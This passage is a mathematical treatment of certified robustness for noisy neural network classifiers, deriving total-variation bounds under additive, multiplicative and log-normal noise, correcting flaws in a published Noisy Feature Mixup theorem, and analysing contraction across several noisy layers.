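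For a classifier, the same use of Jensen's inequality covers an attacker who changes some images much more than others, as long as the mean norm of the changes is at most $r$. The average increase in error probability is still at most $2\Phi(Lr/2\sigma)-1$, so the error rate satisfies the same $R+\varepsilon$ bound as for equal changes of norm $r$.

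## Proof for multiplicative Gaussian noise

Multiplicative noise scales each feature by a random factor, so large activations receive more noise than small ones. With additive noise on top, the noisy features are

$$z = (1+\sigma_{\mathrm{mult}}\,\xi)\odot g(x) + \sigma_{\mathrm{add}}\,\xi' ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the entries of $\xi$ and $\xi'$ are independent standard normal variables. Each noisy feature is normal with mean $g_i$ and variance

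$$s_i^2=\sigma_{\mathrm{add}}^2+\sigma_{\mathrm{mult}}^2\,g_i^2 .$$

An input change that moves $g_i$ therefore changes the variance as well as the mean. By the data-processing inequality, any upper bound on the TV distance at the noisy layer still holds at the output, so we only need to recalculate that distance.

### Why the equal-covariance formula fails

The formula for additive noise relies on a flat boundary midway between the two means. When the variances differ, the logarithm of the density ratio contains a squared term. In one dimension, the narrower density is then larger only on an interval.

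If an attack moves a feature from 1 to 1.1, with $\sigma_{\mathrm{add}}=0.1$ and $\sigma_{\mathrm{mult}}=0.3$, the variance of the noisy feature rises from 0.100 to 0.119. The density before the attack exceeds the density after it between −0.19 and 1.14, and the TV distance between them is 0.125. The additive formula gives 0.126 with the original variance and 0.115 with the new one, which is too small to be a valid bound.

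The error grows with the change in activation. With $\sigma_{\mathrm{add}}=0$ and an activation that goes from 1 to 2, the additive formula gives 0.90 using the variance at 1 and 0.60 using the variance at 2, while the true distance is 0.75.

### The theorem in *Noisy Feature Mixup*

*Noisy Feature Mixup* (Lim, Erichson and colleagues, 2021) gives a TV bound for a network with this kind of noise. The paper is mainly about a training method. Each training step picks a random layer, computes that layer's features for two batches of images, and takes a weighted average of the features and of the labels. It then applies additive and multiplicative noise to the averaged features and runs the remaining layers as usual. The TV bound, Theorem 5 in the appendix, applies to a network that also injects Gaussian noise when it makes predictions.

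The proof adapts Pinot and colleagues' approach. The data-processing inequality disposes of the later layers, which leaves the TV distance between the noisy versions of $g(x)$ and $g(x+\tau)$. To measure how far the features move, Lim and colleagues use an exact expression instead of a Lipschitz constant:

$$g(x+\tau)-g(x)=\Big(\int_0^1 \nabla g(x+t\tau)\,dt\Big)\,\tau .$$

Here $\nabla g$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the input. The matrix in brackets is the average Jacobian along the straight line from $x$ to $x+\tau$. If $J$ is the largest singular value of this average, the features move by at most $J\|\tau\|$.

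$J$ never exceeds $L$ and can be much smaller. For example, a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its average slope between −0.5 and 0.5 is 0.5. Over that interval, $J$ gives the true output change of 0.5, while $L$ allows a change of 1. But $J$ depends on $\tau$, which the attacker chooses, so a certificate needs the largest $J$ over all permitted changes. The practical way to bound that maximum is with a local Lipschitz constant.

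For the last step, Lim and colleagues use a theorem that Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018), in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians*, stated for two Gaussians with different means and covariances. Lemma 3 of *Noisy Feature Mixup* applies it to the noisy features. For an $\ell_2$ attack of size $r<1$, the resulting guarantee is

$$\varepsilon=\tfrac92\min\{1,\max\{A,B\}\},$$

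$$A=\frac{r\,\sigma_{\mathrm{mult}}^2\,(J^2+2\|g(x)\|J)}{\sigma_{\mathrm{add}}^2+\sigma_{\mathrm{mult}}^2\beta^2},\qquad B=\frac{rJ}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\mathrm{add}}^2+\sigma_{\mathrm{mult}}^2\beta^2}}\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\rho_i^2}.$$

The theorem assumes a constant $\beta>0$ with $gg^{\top}\ge\beta^2I$ at every input, meaning that $gg^{\top}-\beta^2I$ has no negative eigenvalue. $A$ bounds the relative change in variance along the direction in which the features move, and the $\rho_i$ are the relative changes perpendicular to it. In the printed theorem, $J$ and the $\rho_i$ in $B$ appear inside a supremum over inputs.

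### Errors in the theorem

The theorem uses the covariance $\sigma_{\mathrm{add}}^2I+\sigma_{\mathrm{mult}}^2gg^{\top}$, which is correct if the same random number multiplies every feature. If the noise is independent for each feature, the covariance is $\sigma_{\mathrm{add}}^2I+\sigma_{\mathrm{mult}}^2\,\mathrm{diag}(g^2)$. Lemma 1 of the same paper has this diagonal form.

Independent noise factors protect against some attacks much better than a shared factor does. Suppose two features both equal 1, with the same noise levels as before, and an attack raises one and lowers the other by the same small amount. A shared factor moves both features up or down together, so it adds no noise in the direction of the attack, and the standard deviation in that direction is only 0.1. Independent factors give a standard deviation of 0.32 in every direction.

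The theorem assumes $gg^{\top}\ge\beta^2I$ in more than one dimension, which is impossible. The matrix $gg^{\top}$ has rank one, so $v^{\top}gg^{\top}v=0$ for any nonzero $v$ perpendicular to $g$. No network meets the theorem's conditions as printed, so it guarantees nothing. The corresponding assumption for the diagonal covariance, that every activation has magnitude at least $\beta$, is reasonable.

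Lemma 3 avoids the contradiction if $\beta=0$, but it contains another mistake. In the May 2020 version of their paper, Devroye and colleagues take the maximum of three separate quantities. With $v=\mu_1-\mu_2$, these are

$$\frac{|v^{\top}(\Sigma_1-\Sigma_2)v|}{v^{\top}\Sigma_1v},\qquad \frac{v^{\top}v}{\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma_1v}},\qquad \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\rho_i^2}.$$

The middle one is the size of the shift relative to the noise in that direction. Lim and colleagues multiply it by the third to form $B$. With purely additive noise, the covariance never changes, so every $\rho_i$ is zero and $A$ and $B$ are both zero. The lemma then implies that two Gaussians with different means are identical. In a remark after the theorem, they correctly give $B$ as about $r/\sigma_{\mathrm{add}}$ in this case, which agrees with the source but not with their formula.

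Restoring the three separate quantities does not fix the proof, because Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018) later withdrew the upper bound. Their revised version, which has the narrower title *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians with the same mean*, explains that the upper bound's proof was incorrect. It keeps the lower bound for different means and a two-sided bound for Gaussians with the same mean.

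A simple example shows that the withdrawn bound is false. Let the first Gaussian have two independent coordinates of variance 1 and mean $(0.01, 0)$. Let the second have mean zero and the same variances, but a correlation of 1/2 between the coordinates. The shift is 0.01, and both Gaussians have the same variances along the shift and perpendicular to it, so the bound gives $\tfrac92\times0.01=0.045$. But the two coordinates have the same sign with probability 1/2 under the first Gaussian and 2/3 under the second, so the TV distance is at least 1/6. The bound does not account for the correlation between the direction of the shift and the other directions.

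The extension to $\ell_\infty$ attacks has a smaller flaw. $A$ comes from an expression containing the squared $\ell_2$ length of the perturbation, which can reach $d\alpha^2$ for an $\ell_\infty$ attack of size $\alpha$ on $d$ pixel values. The theorem allows only $\sqrt d$ times the larger of $\alpha$ and $\alpha^2$. For 3,072 values and $\alpha=8/255$, the squared length can reach 3.0, but the theorem allows only 1.7.

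The conference version, *Noisy Feature Mixup* (2022), prints Theorem 5 and Lemma 3 without corrections. Even if corrected, they would not apply to the networks in the paper's experiments, because Lim and colleagues inject noise only during training, so the deployed networks are deterministic. Training with noise may well make such networks harder to attack, but that has to be tested experimentally.

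The bound would also be very loose. For purely additive noise, the corrected version gives $4.5\,Lr/\sigma$, which for small changes is about 11 times the exact distance of about $0.4\,Lr/\sigma$. The bound exceeds 1 once $Lr/\sigma$ passes 0.22.

With multiplicative noise, $A$ can be much worse because it grows with the length of the feature vector. For 1,000 features all equal to 1, with $J=1$, $\beta=0$ and the noise levels of the running example, $\varepsilon$ reaches 1 at $r\approx0.0004$. A valid bound derived below is 0.002 at that radius.

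### A bound from the KL divergence

For independent noise, a sound bound needs only two standard facts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between distributions with densities $p$ and $q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\int p(z)\log\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\,dz ,$$

and Pinsker's inequality states that $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)/2}$. When the coordinates are independent, the logarithm of the density ratio is a sum over coordinates, so the KL divergence is a sum too. Let the attack change $g_i$ to $g_i'$ and $s_i$ to $s_i'$. Working out the integral for each Gaussian coordinate and applying Pinsker's inequality gives

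$$\mathrm{TV}\le\frac12\sqrt{\sum_i\left[\frac{(g_i'-g_i)^2}{s_i'^2}+\frac{s_i^2}{s_i'^2}-1-\log\frac{s_i^2}{s_i'^2}\right]} .$$

The first term in the bracket comes from the change in the mean. The other three together come from the change in the variance, and they sum to zero when the variance stays the same.

In the example of a feature moving from 1 to 1.1, the mean contributes 0.084 and the variance 0.014. Half the square root of their sum is 0.157, so the TV distance is at most about 0.16. With additive noise alone, the same shift would give 0.38. The multiplicative noise therefore helps considerably at this activation, and the change in variance it causes adds little to the bound.

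Swapping the original and changed distributions gives a slightly different KL divergence, which here leads to a bound of 0.170. TV distance is symmetric, so both bounds are valid and one can use the smaller.

Devroye and colleagues give the corresponding bound for any two Gaussians with invertible covariances, including correlated noise. They also give one based on the Hellinger distance, which measures the difference between the square roots of two densities. For independent coordinates, their Hellinger bound is

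$$\mathrm{TV}\le h\sqrt{2-h^2},\qquad h^2=1-\prod_i\sqrt{\frac{2s_is_i'}{s_i^2+s_i'^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(g_i'-g_i)^2}{4(s_i^2+s_i'^2)}\right).$$

This bound never exceeds 1, so it remains informative for large changes. For additive noise and a shift of $2\sigma$, Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of 1, which is useless, while the Hellinger bound is 0.80 and the true distance is 0.68. For small shifts the two bounds are nearly equal.

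Arbas, Ashtiani and Liaw (2023), in *Polynomial Time and Private Learning of Unbounded Gaussian Mixture Models*, proved the replacement for the withdrawn theorem. They define

$$\Delta=\max\left\{\big\|\Sigma_1^{-1/2}\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{-1/2}-I\big\|_F,\;\big\|\Sigma_1^{-1/2}(\mu_1-\mu_2)\big\|_2\right\},$$

where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Their theorem is that $\Delta/200\le\mathrm{TV}\le\Delta/\sqrt2$. Unlike the withdrawn bound, it accounts for all the correlations.

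The theorem covers only TV distances below 1/600, which is far too small for most certificates. The upper bound holds much more widely, because it follows from the KL divergence and Pinsker's inequality. If $\lambda$ is the relative change in variance along some direction, its contribution $\lambda-\log(1+\lambda)$ is at most $\lambda^2$ whenever $\lambda\ge-2/3$. The upper bound therefore holds as long as the variance in every direction stays at least a third of its original value.

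One can also repair the original argument with the parts of Devroye and colleagues' work that still hold. The repaired argument first changes the mean with the covariance fixed, then changes the covariance with the mean fixed. The equal-covariance formula gives the TV distance for the first step. For the second, Devroye and colleagues' same-mean theorem gives a TV distance of at most $\tfrac32\sqrt{\sum\lambda_i^2}$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the relative changes in variance. By the triangle inequality, the total distance is at most the sum of the distances for the two steps.

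For the single feature that moves from 1 to 1.1, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | TV distance |
|---|---|
| Exact value | 0.125 |
| KL divergence and Pinsker's inequality | 0.157 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.162 |
| Upper bound of Arbas and colleagues | 0.21 |
| Mean first, then variance | 0.35 |
| One-dimensional theorem of Devroye and colleagues | 0.38 |

With many features, the exact distance is harder to compute because no closed form is known for the general case. *Approximating the Total Variation Distance between Gaussians* (Bhattacharyya, Feng and Srivastava, 2025) gives an algorithm that approximates it to any chosen relative accuracy in polynomial time. The algorithm first changes coordinates so that both covariance matrices are diagonal, as they already are for independent multiplicative noise. It then divides each coordinate's range into finitely many cells and applies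 an existing algorithm for products of discrete distributions.

The number of operations grows roughly as $n^3/\epsilon^2$ for $n$ features and relative error $\epsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 3,072 features and a 10% error, this is about three trillion operations. When the distance is not tiny, random sampling takes less computation, since an absolute error of 0.01 requires on the order of 10,000 samples.

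Both methods compare one known pair of feature vectors. A certificate has to cover every change the attacker could make, so a formula that bounds the worst case is more useful.

### A guarantee for every input

The KL bound extends to all inputs if the means and standard deviations of the noisy features change gradually with the input. Suppose $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, the vector of standard deviations $s(x)$ has Lipschitz constant $L_s$, and every standard deviation is at least $s_{\min}$.

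Join the original means and standard deviations to the changed ones by a straight line, and divide the line into many small steps. For a step that changes the means by $d\mu_i$ and the standard deviations by $ds_i$, the KL divergence is approximately

$$\frac12\sum_i\frac{d\mu_i^2+2\,ds_i^2}{s_i^2}.$$

Pinsker's inequality turns this into a bound on the TV distance for the step, and by the triangle inequality the total distance is at most the sum over the steps. As the steps shrink, the approximation error disappears, leaving

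$$\varepsilon=\frac{r}{2s_{\min}}\sqrt{L^2+2L_s^2}.$$

With multiplicative noise, the standard deviation $\sqrt{\sigma_{\mathrm{add}}^2+\sigma_{\mathrm{mult}}^2g_i^2}$ changes by at most $\sigma_{\mathrm{mult}}$ per unit change in $g_i$. This gives $L_s\le\sigma_{\mathrm{mult}}L$. If every activation has magnitude at least $\beta$ at every input, then

$$\varepsilon=\frac{Lr}{2}\sqrt{\frac{1+2\sigma_{\mathrm{mult}}^2}{\sigma_{\mathrm{add}}^2+\sigma_{\mathrm{mult}}^2\beta^2}} .$$

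This is a valid version of the result Lim and colleagues set out to prove, with the same denominator. In the running example, $Lr=0.1$ and $\beta=1$ give 0.172, only slightly above the bound for the specific pair. The factor $1+2\sigma_{\mathrm{mult}}^2$ accounts for the changing variance, and at $\sigma_{\mathrm{mult}}=0.3$ it raises $\varepsilon$ by less than 9%.

A second argument needs no lower limit on the activations. Suppose an observer sees the random factors $\xi$ as well as the noisy features. Discarding $\xi$ is a form of processing, so the observer's TV distance is at least as large as the one to be bounded. Once $\xi$ is known, the remaining noise is purely additive, and the features' shift is $(1+\sigma_{\mathrm{mult}}\xi)\odot(g(x+\tau)-g(x))$. The mean squared length of this shift is at most $(1+\sigma_{\mathrm{mult}}^2)L^2r^2$. Applying the additive formula for each $\xi$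 and averaging with Jensen's inequality gives

$$\varepsilon=2\Phi\!\left(\frac{Lr\sqrt{1+\sigma_{\mathrm{mult}}^2}}{2\sigma_{\mathrm{add}}}\right)-1 .$$

This bound also covers a single factor shared by all features, the case that matches Theorem 5's covariance. The multiplicative noise does not lower this bound, so in the running example it is 0.40, much worse than the 0.172 from small steps. It is better when some activations may be near zero, because the bound from small steps rises to 0.54 with $\beta=0$.

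Lim and colleagues train with $\sigma_{\mathrm{add}}=0.4$ and $\sigma_{\mathrm{mult}}=0.2$ in several experiments. If the network kept this noise on during prediction, an input change that moved the features by 0.1 would shift the output distribution by at most 0.10, while the corrected form of their bound would give a limit above 1.

### Zero activations and log-normal noise

Without additive noise, a certificate can fail completely when an activation is exactly zero, because multiplicative noise leaves it at zero. If the attack moves the activation to some $\delta\neq0$, the new distribution $N(\delta,\sigma_{\mathrm{mult}}^2\delta^2)$ gives zero probability to the value 0, so the TV distance is 1 however small $\delta$ is.

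Activations near zero are almost as much of a problem, because the distance depends only on the ratio of the new activation to the old one. At $\sigma_{\mathrm{mult}}=0.3$, a move from 0.001 to 0.002 gives a distance of 0.75, the same as a move from 1 to 2.

ReLU layers produce many exact zeros. Activations that stay at zero under every permitted change do not affect the bound, but a single one that can become positive makes it vacuous.

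Additive noise removes the failure, and it then provides nearly all the protection at zero. With both kinds of noise at the levels of the running example, moving an activation from 0 to 0.1 gives a TV distance of 0.38, three times that of moving it from 1 to 1.1, so an attacker would target small activations.

If the activations are positive, log-normal noise gives an exact formula. Each feature becomes $z_i=g_ie^{\sigma\xi_i}$, so its factor is always positive. Taking logarithms gives

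$$\log z_i=\log g_i+\sigma\xi_i ,$$

which is additive noise of fixed scale. The logarithm is invertible, so it leaves the TV distance unchanged, and the additive formula applies to the logarithms:

$$\mathrm{TV}=2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\log g(x+\tau)-\log g(x)\|}{2\sigma}\right)-1 .$$

When an activation moves from 1 to 1.1 with $\sigma=0.3$, the total-variation distance is 0.126. If every activation is at least $\beta$, taking logarithms multiplies distances by at most $1/\beta$, which gives $\varepsilon=2\Phi(Lr/(2\beta\sigma))-1$.

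The logarithm is still undefined at zero, so for ReLU features a designer can add a constant $c>0$ before multiplying, which makes $\beta$ equal to $c$. The noise then has the same uniform guarantee as additive noise of scale $c\sigma$, but a larger standard deviation at every activation. With $c=1$ and $\sigma=0.3$, its standard deviation is about 0.32 at an activation of 0 and 3.5 at an activation of 10, compared with 0.3 for the additive noise.

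Multiplicative noise is therefore poorly suited to uniform certificates against attacks with a fixed norm, though it can give a better certificate for a particular input whose activations all stay large.

With purely multiplicative noise, training also cannot weaken the noise by scaling up the features, because the noise grows by the same factor. In the certificate, $L$ and $\beta$ grow by that factor too, so $\varepsilon$ does not change.

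### Noise levels that a network chooses

Some networks compute the width of the noise from the input. A variational autoencoder, for example, encodes each input $x$ as a Gaussian with mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviations $s(x)$, then decodes a random draw from it. Certifying such a network requires limits on how fast both $\mu$ and $s$ can change with $x$.

The bound from small steps applies with $\mu$ in place of $g$. If both maps have Lipschitz constant 1 and every standard deviation is at least 0.5, an input change of norm 0.1 gives $\varepsilon=0.17$. With constant standard deviations of 0.5, the same method gives $\varepsilon=0.10$.

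The decoder's Lipschitz constant matters only for a different guarantee, which bounds how far the reconstruction moves, because a decoder can turn a small latent change into a large change in the image.

Choosing one noise level $\sigma(x)$ for a whole image is harder, because every noisy pixel carries a little information about $\sigma(x)$. With 3,072 pixel values, changing $\sigma$ by 1% produces a TV distance of about 0.30, even if the image stays the same.

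The vector of standard deviations in the bound repeats $\sigma(x)$ once per pixel value, so $L_s$ is $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$ times the Lipschitz constant of $\sigma(x)$. The changing variance contributes less to the bound than the shift in the mean only if $\sigma(x)$ changes by no more than 0.013 per unit of distance between inputs.

Dual randomised smoothing, a method from 2025, avoids this problem by keeping the noise level constant near each input. One smoothed network selects the level, and a second smoothed network classifies the image using that level. The first network's certificate proves that its selection does not change within some radius. The covariance is constant inside that radius, so the ordinary analysis of additive noise applies to the second network. The combined guarantee holds only within the smaller of the two networks' certified radii. Nearby images outside this smaller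 radius may receive quite different noise levels without affecting the proof.

### Noise on the parameter of a transformation

Multiplicative noise is better suited to multiplicative attacks. Suppose an attacker brightens an image by multiplying every pixel by 1.01. Independent log-normal noise with $\sigma=0.3$ on each of 3,072 values gives a TV distance of 0.64. A single log-normal factor shared by the whole image gives 0.013, because the noise, like the attack, scales every pixel by the same factor. But the shared factor doesn't protect against other changes, such as brightening one pixel and darkening another.

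Muravev and Petiushko (2021), in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, apply this idea to gamma correction. Gamma correction raises every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a power $\gamma$, which lightens or darkens the mid-tones. Two corrections in a row multiply their powers:

$$(p^{\gamma_1})^{\gamma_2}=p^{\gamma_1\gamma_2}.$$

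Random gamma correction is therefore multiplicative noise on a single number, so the bound does not depend on the number of pixels. If the random power is log-normal, an attack with power $\gamma$ shifts the logarithm of the random power by $\log\gamma$. The TV distance between the output distributions is then at most $2\Phi(|\log\gamma|/2\sigma)-1$. For $\gamma=1.1$ and $\sigma=0.3$, the bound is 0.126, the same as for the single activation.

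The calculation treats pixel values as real numbers. In an ordinary 8-bit image, rounding after the attacker's correction keeps the two powers from combining exactly, so a complete certificate must allow for the rounding error.

Muravev and Petiushko compared several distributions for the random power. The Rayleigh distribution, which takes only positive values and has a longer tail on the right, gave better certificates than Gaussian, Laplace or uniform noise for some values of the attack parameter. A direct calculation for a Rayleigh-distributed power gives a TV distance of 0.07 at $\gamma=1.1$. This distance does not depend on the distribution's scale parameter, because the scale multiplies the original and attacked powers equally. Increasing the scale therefore does not strengthen the guarantee, whereas increasing $\sigma$ in the log-normal case does.

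## Proofs for noise in several layers

When only one layer is noisy, the ordinary data-processing inequality guarantees that later layers cannot increase the TV distance. A later layer that adds fresh noise can shrink the distance by a fixed factor below 1. A theorem that gives such a factor is called a strong data-processing inequality.

### Dobrushin's coefficient

Let $K$ be a noisy layer. Write $K(u)$ for the distribution of its output when the value $u$ enters it, and $K(P)$ for the distribution when the entering value has distribution $P$. The layer's contraction coefficient is

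$$\eta=\sup_{P\neq Q}\frac{\mathrm{TV}(K(P),K(Q))}{\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}=\sup_{u,u'}\mathrm{TV}\big(K(u),K(u')\big).$$

The first expression covers every pair of distributions, which is too many to check. Dobrushin showed in 1956 that checking pairs of single points is enough, as Polyanskiy and Wu (2014) recount in *Dissipation of information in channels with input constraints*. For TV distance, $\eta$ is known as Dobrushin's coefficient.

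The proof changes one step of the coupling argument for the data-processing inequality. When the two values $u$ and $u'$ entering the layer differ, we draw the outputs jointly instead of separately, so that they differ with probability $\mathrm{TV}(K(u),K(u'))$. This is at most the second supremum, so the outputs differ with probability at most that supremum times $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. The first supremum is at least as large as the second, because point masses at two distinct points are distributions at TV distance 1.

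Suppose the layer computes features $f(u)$ and adds Gaussian noise of scale $\sigma$ to each. If the features always lie in a set of diameter $D$, meaning that no two of its points are further apart than $D$, the one-layer formula gives

$$\eta=2\Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{2\sigma}\right)-1 .$$

If the layer never produces two feature vectors $D$ apart, the true coefficient is smaller and the formula gives only an upper bound. The formula does not involve a Lipschitz constant, so it holds for any weights that keep the layer's features in the set.

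### The product bound

Let $\varepsilon_1$ be the TV bound after the first noisy layer, and let $\eta_2,\dots,\eta_k$ be the coefficients of the later noisy layers. Then

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(m(x),m(x+\tau)\big)\le\varepsilon_1\,\eta_2\,\eta_3\cdots\eta_k .$$

The first noisy layer's two output distributions are at most $\varepsilon_1$ apart in total variation. Each later noisy layer multiplies this distance by at most its own coefficient, and the noiseless layers in between cannot increase it, so the final distance is at most $\varepsilon_1$ times the product of the later coefficients. Polyanskiy and Wu use the same product for a message passing through a chain of noisy relays.

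With $D=2\sigma$, the coefficient is $2\Phi(1)-1\approx0.68$. Three more such layers multiply the bound by $0.68^3\approx0.32$, so $\varepsilon$ falls from 0.10 to about 0.03.

Some networks attain the product exactly. Suppose each later layer outputs $\sigma$ if the value entering it is positive and $-\sigma$ otherwise, then adds noise of scale $\sigma$. The noise flips the sign with probability 0.16. If the first noisy value is positive with probability 0.55 for the original image and 0.45 for the altered one, the difference of 0.10 falls to 0.068 after one more layer and 0.032 after three. Proving a smaller bound therefore requires more information about the weights than the diameter of the features.

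The product requires that the noise in each layer be independent and that each layer receive the input only through the previous layer's noisy output. Gaussian noise can take any value, so the features must also be bounded again before each new injection. A residual network adds each layer's input to its output, so the sum contains the earlier noise and is unbounded unless the designer clips it.

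### Unbounded features

If $f(u)$ can take values arbitrarily far apart, some pairs of points produce noisy outputs that hardly overlap, so $\eta=1$ and the product gives no improvement.

Limiting the mean square of the features does not guarantee that noise shrinks TV distance by a fixed factor below 1. Polyanskiy and Wu show this with two distributions that both put probability $1-t$ on zero. One puts the remaining $t$ on $a$ and the other on $-a$, so the TV distance between them is $t$. Gaussian noise with $\sigma=1$ multiplies this distance by $2\Phi(a)-1$, which approaches 1 as $a$ grows. However large $a$ is, a small enough $t$ keeps the mean square $ta^2$ within any given positive limit.

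Some shrinkage remains, but not by a constant factor. When the mean squared length of the features is at most $\sigma^2$, Polyanskiy and Wu prove that a TV distance of $t$ becomes at most

$$t\left(2\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt t}\right)-1\right),$$

in any number of dimensions. A distance of 1 falls to 0.68 and a distance of 0.5 to 0.42, but 0.10 only falls to 0.0998. If every feature vector has length at most $\sigma$, then $D=2\sigma$ and 0.10 falls to 0.068. An average limit therefore does almost nothing for the small distances that a certificate concerns. Over a chain of $n$ layers it can leave a dependence on the original message that decays only as $1/\log n$, whereas a hard limit makes it decay exponentially.

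Mutual information, which measures how much one random quantity reveals about another, behaves even worse. *Strong Data Processing Inequalities for Input Constrained Additive Noise Channels* (Calmon, Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) proves that Gaussian noise on a single feature with limited mean square always destroys some mutual information, but that the ordinary data-processing inequality cannot be improved for infinitely many features. For some divergences, stronger conditions on the distribution can replace a hard limit. *The strong data processing inequality under the heat flow* (2024) proves that the chi-squared and KL divergences contract when the Poincaré and log-Sobolev constants are bounded, which roughly rules out distributions that split into distant clumps.

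### What bounded features cost

A designer can limit the diameter to $D=2c$ by clipping, which shortens any feature vector longer than $c$ to length $c$. This limit holds for any number of features. At $D=2\sigma$, the feature vector has length at most $\sigma$, while the noise vector typically has length $10\sigma$ if there are 100 features. Clipping also discards any information in the lengths of vectors longer than $c$.

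Activation functions such as tanh, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, bound each feature separately, so the diameter for $d$ features is $2\sqrt d$. At $\sigma=1$ the coefficient is 0.68 for one feature, 0.95 for four and 0.997 for nine, so a layer of ordinary width barely contracts the total-variation distance. With 100 features, a coefficient of 0.68 requires $\sigma=10$, ten times the largest value a feature can have.

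### Lipschitz layers need no bound on the features

Dobrushin's coefficient treats later layers as if they could stretch any small difference to the full diameter. A proof that limits stretching can do better. If each of the $k-1$ later maps has Lipschitz constant at most 1, and all $k$ noisy layers use the same $\sigma$, then

$$\varepsilon=2\Phi\!\left(\frac{Lr}{2\sigma\sqrt k}\right)-1,$$

even for unbounded features. With one noisy layer and $\varepsilon=0.10$, adding three more halves the bound to 0.05.

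This argument comes from work on the privacy of training algorithms. *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (2018) introduced it and showed that the worst case is when every map is the identity, so the noises add up to a single noise of scale $\sigma\sqrt k$. *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) presents the proof using two lemmas about the Rényi divergence. One shows that each layer's noise can hide part of the shift, and the other shows that the next map does not enlarge the rest.

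*Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy* (2024) replaces these lemmas with an auxiliary process, which also gives the TV bound above. This process is a run on the altered input that uses the same noise as the run on the original input and is shifted towards that run at each noisy layer. The maps do not stretch distances, so $k$ shifts of length at most $Lr/k$ make the two runs meet at the last noisy layer. Distinguishing the shifted run from an ordinary run on the altered input is no easier than detecting $k$ separate shifts of length $Lr/k$ in Gaussian noise. Their combined Euclidean length is $\sqrt k\cdot Lr/k=Lr/\sqrt k$.

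The guarantee is the same as for noise of scale $\sigma\sqrt k$ at the first layer alone. Spreading the noise over several layers therefore does not improve the certificate, and it requires a Lipschitz bound on layers that would not otherwise need one.

### The accuracy cap

Contraction applies to every pair of inputs, including pairs from different classes. However well the earlier layers separate two classes, the TV distance between the classes' output distributions is at most the product $\eta$ of the later layers' contraction coefficients. If the classes are equally common, a single draw gives the right class with probability at most $(1+\eta)/2$. Three layers with $D=2\sigma$ therefore limit single-draw accuracy to about 66%.

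The table shows the effect of three later layers when $\varepsilon_1=0.10$:

| $D/\sigma$ | Coefficient per layer | Final $\varepsilon$ | Highest two-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.006 | 53% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.032 | 66% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.065 | 83% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.087 | 93% |
| 6 | 0.997 | 0.099 | 99.6% |

The cap is lower with more classes. For $C$ equally common classes it is $1/C+(1-1/C)\eta$, because the probability of outputting a class's label is at most $\eta$ higher for inputs from that class than for inputs from any one reference class. For ten classes and $D=2\sigma$, the cap is 39%.

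Replacing a two-class network's answer with a fair coin flip about 68% of the time would multiply $\varepsilon$ by 0.32 and cap accuracy at 66%, the same effect as the three layers with $D=2\sigma$. Adding noise at the first layer instead can reduce accuracy much less. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.10 to 0.032 this way takes about 3.2 times as much noise, but a single draw can still be right 94% of the time if the two classes have features $10\sigma$ apart, where $\sigma$ is the original noise level.

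For single draws, the lost accuracy outweighs the gain in stability. Let $R^*$ be the lowest error rate that any two-class classifier could achieve from the first layer's noisy features. The TV distance between the classes is then $1-2R^*$, and contraction reduces it to at most $\eta(1-2R^*)$. The error rate after the later layers is therefore at least

$$\frac{1-\eta}{2}+\eta R^* .$$

Suppose $R^*=0.05$ and $\varepsilon_1=0.10$. The best classifier after the first noisy layer has an error rate under attack of at most 0.15. With the three further layers, the error rate without an attack is at least 0.357, and adding the smaller $\varepsilon$ of 0.032 gives an upper bound on the error rate under attack that is no lower than 0.389. The later noise therefore makes sense only if changes in the output distribution are themselves harmful, as they are in privacy, or if the hardware is noisy anyway.

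The cap does not apply to a majority vote, which can be right every time even if each draw is right only 66% of the time. But contraction does not extend the certified radius of a two-class vote. If the vote is right on one image from each class, the average of their gaps $p_1-p_2$ is at most $\eta$. Certifying both images requires each gap to exceed $2\varepsilon_1\eta$, which is possible only if $\varepsilon_1<1/2$. The same limit holds without the later noise. Estimating a gap a third as large with the same relative accuracy also takes about ten times as many runs.

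### Depth and width in noisy binary networks

For networks with unreliable components, contraction is a problem to overcome. Zhou, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Information contraction in noisy binary neural networks and its implications*, study networks in which each neuron outputs 0 or 1 and gives the wrong value with probability $\xi$, independently of the others. They prove that a layer of $n$ such neurons multiplies the mutual information with the input by at most

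$$1-(4\xi-4\xi^2)^n .$$

For a fully connected network without skip connections, the factors of successive layers multiply.

At $\xi=0.1$, the factor is 0.64 for one neuron, 0.95 for three and 0.99996 for ten. Ten layers of three neurons could therefore keep at most 62% of the information, and ten layers of ten neurons at most 99.96%. Wider layers raise the limit because they can carry redundant copies of a signal, but each additional layer can lose more information.

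Zhou and colleagues use this to show that the minimum number of hidden neurons a network needs to compute any non-constant function with a given reliability grows with its depth. Without noise, the known lower bounds fall with depth, since shallow networks can need many more neurons than deep ones to compute the same function. Their example is parity, which asks whether the number of ones in the input is odd. For 500 million inputs, $\xi=0.37$ and a permitted error rate of 40%, the combined lower bound is smallest at four layers, where it is 62 neurons. The noiseless bound for up to six layers is about 7. Either bound may be unachievable, so the best depth may not be four.

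These theorems establish limits on what a noisy network can compute, but do not certify its predictions against attack. They cover only binary neurons, and Zhou and colleagues leave continuous activations to future work.

### Generalisation bounds

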